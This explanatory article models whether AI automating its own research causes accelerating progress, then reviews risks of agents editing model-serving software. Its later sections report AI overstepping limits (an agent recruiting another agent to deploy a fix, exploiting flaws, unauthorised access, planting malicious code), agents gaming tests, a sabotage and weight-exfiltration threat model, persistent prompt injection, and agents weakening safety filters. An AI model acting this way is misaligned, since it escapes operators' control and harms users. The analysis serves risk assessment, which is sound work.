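The constant *c* sets the starting pace. λ measures the return to more effort. If λ is 0.6, 1% more effort speeds up progress by only about 0.6%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each 1% gain in efficiency slows further progress by about 0.4% at the same effort.

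Now let agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as much agent work, so *E* is proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The table shows one case where λ is larger and one where it is smaller, both starting at a pace that would double efficiency in 12 months.

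| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate proportional to | *S*^0.2 | *S*^(−0.3) |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 22.4 months |

In the first case, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. Taken literally, this leads to infinite efficiency in under eight years, but a physical limit or a shortage of some other input would stop it first. The model can be used to estimate whether progress speeds up at the start, but not where the acceleration ends.

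The ratio λ ÷ β, usually written *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. It is 1.5 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. If agents do all the research and software efficiency alone determines how much they do, ρ in the earlier sum equals *r*, so the sum and the growth model have the same threshold of 1.

### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

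Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this model to AI software as a whole, including training methods and model designs as well as serving. Their essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviews estimates of *r* from several fields of software and concludes that it is probably above 1, although the data are limited. If they are right, software progress would speed up without any new chips once AI could replace human researchers entirely.

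A later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), adds a limit on how far software can improve and lets *r* fall as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also mentions economic models that predict many years of progress within months.

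The feedback loop can produce large gains even when *r* is below the threshold of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has an unusually good record of effort and results. At 0.8 the loop fizzles out, but by the formula above it still multiplies a lasting first gain by five. Their estimates for other kinds of software were mostly above 1, with wide ranges.

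All of these figures come from periods when people did the research. The researchers' computing power was also growing, so some of the progress credited to effort may have come from better hardware. This confusion between effort and computing power is the main dispute about the model.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

Agents can easily think of a new training method, but testing it requires training a model with it. In essays for Epoch AI, Erdil and other sceptics argue that research needs experiments as well as thought, and that making thought easier does not by itself increase the number of experiments that fixed hardware can run. Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which AI improves itself without human help, computing power alone would set the pace, according to The Decoder.

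How tight the limit is depends on how well extra thinking can stand in for missing experiments. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *X* the amount of experimenting, both equal to 1 today and equally important. A common way to combine them is

speed of progress = [½ × *T*^(−*m*) + ½ × *X*^(−*m*)]^(−1 ÷ *m*),

where a larger *m* means that thinking is a worse substitute. With *m* = 1 this is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking and half experiments. The table keeps the experiments fixed and increases only the thinking.

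| *m* | Speed of progress with 10 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | No limit |

With ten times as much thinking, the four rows are still close together, although their limits differ enormously. A laboratory could therefore become two or three times faster without anyone learning from the speedup which row is correct.

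Davidson replied to the sceptics in 2025 that *X* need not stay fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, and better researchers learn more from each one. He also pointed out that the largest models grew so fast over the past decade that laboratories could run fewer and fewer full-size experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't obviously slow down.

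Data could in principle settle whether small experiments are good enough, but the best attempt so far gave two answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that staff and computing power were good substitutes when they counted all research computing alike, which supports Davidson, but complements when they measured computing power relative to the size of the largest models, which supports the sceptics. With only four companies in the data, the result depends on how computing power is measured.

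In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this meant each researcher's effective output had more than doubled under every standard economic model Kwa tried. This is Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues reject it.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding and half on other work, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding became instant and all the time went to the other work, research would at most double, and so would the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in useful code doesn't fit such a strict bottleneck. If the two kinds of work can partly replace each other, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research.

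The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. One reader replied to Kwa that code that is easier to produce may let a team test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. This objection seems serious, since agents have little reason to write short programs. Kwa's estimate also covers only the researcher's own work, not whether Anthropic had enough GPUs to test what its researchers produced.

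### What Anthropic's 2026 figures add

In the growth model, agents do all the research. Anthropic began publishing figures in September on how close it is to that point, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents AI's share of research as one of three things the public should be able to track. On a scale developed by Epoch AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

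The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

METR's estimate is larger. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and published the results in November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this mainly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the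 benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

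*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a much smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

In the growth model, METR's result is good evidence that effort has risen and that λ isn't tiny. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 2.7 times the effort when λ = 0.6. But a one-off rise in effort speeds up progress whether or not λ exceeds β. The two cases would differ later, when the gain either builds on itself or fades as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's hardware also wasn't fixed, so the result doesn't test what software could do alone.

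METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This finding bears most directly on the sceptics' argument, but outsiders can't check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

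One public result suggests that better AI could ease a shortage of experiments by choosing better ones, so that fewer are needed. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

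### The ceiling on a serving stack

The limit of the feedback loop is easier to calculate for serving alone. If the model, algorithm and chip stay the same, a server that runs at 30% of its hardware limit can become at most 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 times as fast. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that widely used engines reach about 22–38% of the best possible throughput, which leaves a possible speedup of 2.6 to 4.5 times. In their own tests, the possible speedup for the official recipes ranged from 1.4 to about 50 times.

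A factor of 3.3 is less than two doublings, so the loop has little time to accelerate. In the case above with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the server would reach its limit after 19.8 months. At a constant 12 months per doubling it would take 20.8 months, so compounding saves only one month. Both estimates are too short, because the last few percent before a physical limit are usually the hardest to gain. A value of ρ above 1 doesn't raise the limit.

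New research can raise the ceiling on serving performance, for example with a more efficient form of attention, a better draft model or weights stored in fewer bits. Eth and Davidson's argument is mostly about such inventions, so the ceiling does not refute it. But an agent that only tunes the stack for an existing model will run out of improvements to make, probably soon on common hardware.

### What cheaper tokens don't buy

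Cheaper tokens don't shorten the tests that agents run on GPUs. Speed tests took 18.8 hours of the 24-hour run by Lee and colleagues, so even free and instant tokens would have made the run at most 1.28 times as fast.

Testing also requires more runs as the gains shrink. Suppose a server's measured speed has a standard deviation of about 2% between runs, and the operator wants to detect gains at two standard errors. A gain of 4% needs two runs each of the old and new versions. A gain of 1% needs 32 of each, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. This is one reason β is above zero for serving. Faster token generation doesn't shorten the tests, since each has to run for a set time under a steady load.

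Outside the serving team, cheaper tokens speed up research only to the extent that the supply of tokens limits it. If a laboratory uses 40% of its research computing to run models and 60% for training experiments, reducing the computing needed for serving by 20% frees 8% of the total. If the laboratory spreads this across all its research, it has the equivalent of 1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09 times as much research computing. If effort rises in the same proportion and λ is 0.6, progress becomes about 5% faster, which is a useful gain for a company with a large budget but far from an explosion.

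The 40% may be higher in practice because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model generates many answers to each problem through a serving engine, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. In one training task that Wu and colleagues set their agents, each step uses 512 problems with eight answers each, or 4,096 samples. If generating the samples takes 70% of a step's time and serving becomes 1.25 times as fast, the step takes 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 1.25 = 0.86 of its former time, so the laboratory can run 16% more training steps on the same GPUs in the same time.

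Reinforcement learning gives the loop a second path. Cheaper samples allow more training, which can produce a better agent that may find improvements its predecessor missed. Wu and colleagues count this among the ways AI could speed up its own development. This path is slower than buying more tokens for the current agent, since the benefit arrives only with the next trained model. It could still matter more, because in the server benchmarks newer models raised scores far more than extra hours did for older ones.

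## Risks of letting a model change the software that serves it

Every prompt and answer passes through the serving stack. The engine also holds the model's weights in GPU memory, and operators often keep request logs and run safety filters in or next to it. A faulty or malicious change to the stack can therefore affect every user of the service, including the operator's own agents.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

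In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of Claude's answers worse. They came from changes to routing, settings and token selection, which AI agents now change too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* doesn't attribute any of the faults to an agent.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, with full release on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
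| Wrong tokens | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Most likely token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | Worse answers, confirmed only for Haiku 3.5 |

In the first case, the router sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much more common. Users who reached a wrong server also tended to stay on it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A fault that hits a small share of requests can still affect many users if each user sends many requests. For example, if a fault hits 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of encountering it.

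The third fault is the most instructive for anyone who lets an agent clean up an engine's code. Claude's next-token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then get different results for which token was most likely, and the engine sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they rewrote the token-selection code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

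The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For some models, this method returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before the method and whether debugging tools were on. An agent looking for unnecessary work to remove would have had good reason to delete the workaround.

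Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month.

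Such tests are weak because detecting a small drop in quality takes many answers. If a model normally passes 90% of the questions in a test and a fault lowers this to 89.2%, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes nearly 12,000 answers from each version. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on its live systems. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. An agent scored only on speed would have no reason to make that change.

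### Security holes in low-level code

Agents have already written serving code with memory errors. Zeng and colleagues found out-of-bounds reads, and a server that Zhong and colleagues tested had an uninitialised cache.

So far the known consequences are wrong answers and crashes. There is a strong argument, but no known case, that such errors could also become security holes. A serving engine keeps many customers' KV caches in the same GPU memory and reuses each block when a request ends. A kernel that reads one block too far could mix part of one customer's conversation into another's answer.

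Correct code can leak information too. An agent might raise the cache hit rate by letting all customers share stored prefixes. A customer could then guess a text, send it, and learn from an unusually fast first token that somebody else had recently sent the same text. Tests of speed and accuracy would show only an improvement. Zhong and colleagues run agents' servers in isolation with restricted network access, but warn that these precautions don't establish that the generated code is safe.

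### Access to traffic, credentials and weights

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the company limits an agent that diagnoses problems in a live service. When an alert fires, the agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It has permission to read logs, write new documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy anything.

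After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude agent over Slack without being told to. The second agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. Human review stopped the change. This happened at a working company, and the first agent was trying to do its job. Clinton concludes that any assessment of an agent's permissions has to include what the agents it can talk to are able to do.

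Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports other cases of overreach, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. These cases had minimal real-world impact and involved outside organisations' systems, not the software that serves Claude. The risk that a tuning agent would steal customer traffic or model weights is still hypothetical.

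Anthropic's engineers run coding agents on virtual machines that can reach only an approved list of internet addresses. Limits on outgoing data protect model weights better than they protect passwords, because a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a password fits in one line of a log.

### Instructions hidden in logs and issues

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read as data. An agent that repairs servers reads a lot of text written by strangers. A saved crash may include a customer's prompt, and anybody can post to the public issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang. Clinton lists prompt-injected agents among the threats that Anthropic designs against, along with poisoned software packages that an agent treats as safe and installs.

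In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this on other kinds of agents, which update their own weights, memory, tools or program structure. In an ordinary agent, an injection ends with the session. If the agent saves what it has read as a lasting note or a new tool, the injection can affect later sessions without further effort by the attacker. The researchers tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent of this type. They report that all 40 persisted and that the built-in security scanner blocked only one in 40 on this route.

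They also divide the possible points of attack into 25 areas and find no effective defence in 17 of them, though these ratings are their own judgments. Their definition covers only agents that decide by themselves when and what to change, so it excludes an SGLang agent whose patches and skills all go through an engineer. The result becomes relevant once an agent may edit its own skills or notes. In SEIS, a false claim about the test interface spread from one agent's report to the next without any attacker, and a planted instruction could spread the same way.

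### Code that nobody fully understands

The loss of human understanding is already visible at Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

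Claude Code sends requests to the serving stack but isn't part of it. Engine code can be even harder to follow, as with the 7,000-line kernels that Qu and colleagues' agents wrote. Nobody has measured whether hard-to-follow code makes serving incidents last longer. It plausibly would, since explaining the 2025 token fault meant connecting an error in August with a patch from the previous December.

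Agents can make up for some of the lost knowledge. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. The company estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. But a team that depends on an agent for its diagnoses will struggle to diagnose a failure that takes down the agent along with the server.

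### A model that reviews its own work

Anthropic's models also review the code they write. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's automated reviewer, described approval as "still a human call". Clinton now says that Claude approves some changes and that people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Other codebases still require strict human approval. Clinton doesn't say which rule applies to the serving stack.

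Several reviewing agents, each with a narrow task, read every proposed change. Clinton argues that they don't share blind spots, but this may be too optimistic if they run on the same model. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first one missed, the share rises to 12%. Clinton gives no figures on how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap.

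Automated review can catch bugs that people miss. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had let through, and found that Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. The other two thirds would still have reached users.

Outside Anthropic, human review is often missing. Amplifying (2026) examined 268 merged changes by agents in significant public projects and found that 45.5% had a human reviewer. The sample is small and isn't specific to serving engines.

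### Deliberate sabotage

In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists eight ways a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could cause serious harm. At least three concern the serving stack. The model could hide weaknesses in code to help a later model, copy its own weights to another machine, or keep copies of itself running inside the company without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the last of these risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that controls the serving stack would be in a good position to do any of the three, because the stack controls which copies run and often what the logs record.

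The case for this risk rests on argument and on tests in other settings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low" in their system card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company raised its general rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

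The testers had deliberately switched off safeguards in these models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies poor operational security as a cause, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

For serving, that willingness is a more immediate concern than a long-term plot. A safety filter that reads every answer adds delay, so an agent with a latency target can reduce latency by weakening the filter or running it after the user has seen the text. A quality gate made of maths questions wouldn't detect this, because maths questions never trigger the filter. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue more generally that once an agent may rewrite the system containing its safety checks, it can treat the checks as another thing to optimise.

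Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. If a model were misaligned in this way, the company thinks its safeguards, which include code review and sandboxes, would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Outside checks on these estimates have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Short tests before release can also miss problems. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use,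 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### When the agent depends on the server it edits

Even without an attacker or misalignment, an agent on a self-hosted system can disable the model it depends on. Suppose a company runs one open-weight model on one server, and its coding agent uses that model. The agent raises the cache size and restarts the engine, which runs out of memory while loading. The agent can no longer get responses from the model, so it can't read the error message or restore the old setting, and the service stays down until a person fixes it.

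This case is inferred from how the software works, since no study has measured how often it happens. InferenceBench reports failed restarts, but the agent there ran on a separate service and could have tried again.

A server that starts but works badly may be worse than one that fails to start, because the fault can also affect an agent that runs on that server and is trying to repair it. For example, the 2025 fault that put syntax errors into code written by Claude would also have damaged the code such an agent wrote to fix it.

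Operators can protect themselves in several ways. The costs below again use Yeon and colleagues' price of $1.99 an hour for an H100.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model endpoint for the agent | The agent going offline with the server | $382 a day for a second server with eight H100s, or $48 for a smaller model on one |
| A recovery program that the agent can't edit | A long outage after a failed restart | Some engineering time |
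| Staged rollout | A fault reaching all users at once | Spare capacity, for example one server in four during each test |
| Rollback to a saved version | Lasting damage from a bad change | Storage, and slow answers until the cache refills |
| Limited permissions | Leaks and unapproved changes | Waiting for a person or another program to act |

The recovery program is the easiest of these to set up. It saves the last working settings, starts the new version, and sends it a few test requests. If the answers don't arrive within a set time, it restores the old version. The agent's work usually survives the interruption because the agent program keeps the conversation. The operator only has to make sure the agent program retries failed requests.

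Using an outside company's model costs less than running a second server if the agent works only occasionally. But the agent would send source code and logs to that company, which many operators self-host to avoid. A smaller local model keeps the data in-house and may be good enough to undo a change, even if it couldn't have designed it.

Staged rollout is hard for an operator with a single server, because two copies of a large model rarely fit on the same GPUs. Rolling back a change also causes delays, because a restarted engine usually has an empty prefix cache and has to reprocess each open coding session's long prompt from the start.

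### Are ordinary review and testing enough?

Software companies already use code review, automated tests, gradual releases and rollback to deal with engineers' mistakes. One could argue that an agent's patch needs nothing more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes such an approach, which combines several layers of automated checks with human approval based on risk. The aim is to cut manual review time without causing more incidents.

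There is some evidence that automated approval works. Clinton cites Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its code changes automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check of an agent's actions caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual approval did. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions probably stop reading them carefully.

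However, Intercom's figures don't come from a serving engine, and its downtime may have fallen for other reasons. Downtime also misses failures that don't take the service down, such as the 2025 faults that got past Anthropic's ordinary defences.

The amount of code matters too. If faults per line stayed the same and automated review caught a third of those that used to escape, the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic would still mean 8 × ⅔ ≈ 5.3 times as many released faults. The true figure may be lower, since Anthropic considers Claude's code about as good as its engineers' and admits that counting lines overstates output. Clinton doesn't give an incident rate that would settle this. LMSYS reports from its work on SGLang that agents produce more patches but also more mistakes that look plausible, and concludes that review matters more than before.

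Ordinary tests also assume that the author isn't trying to pass them dishonestly, which the gamed tests in SEIS and InferenceBench call into question.

The risk is lower for changes that fail visibly and are easy to undo, such as a new batch limit. Before accepting changes to token selection, shared caches, logs or safety filters, an operator needs a large sample of graded answers, a person's approval, and test requests that each filter is supposed to block.

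### Safety frameworks and laws

Developers' safety frameworks treat self-improvement mainly in terms of the speed of AI research. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the highest level for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign of this could be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a cost similar to the team's.

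Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the August *Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February edition. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the edition didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

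Thresholds like these don't restrict who may edit a serving engine. An agent could write the whole engine without crossing one if research sped up by only a few percent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

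California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Several weeks of worse answers wouldn't meet that definition. Both laws apply to large developers, so a bank or hospital that only lets an agent tune an open-weight model on its own GPUs has no duties under either.
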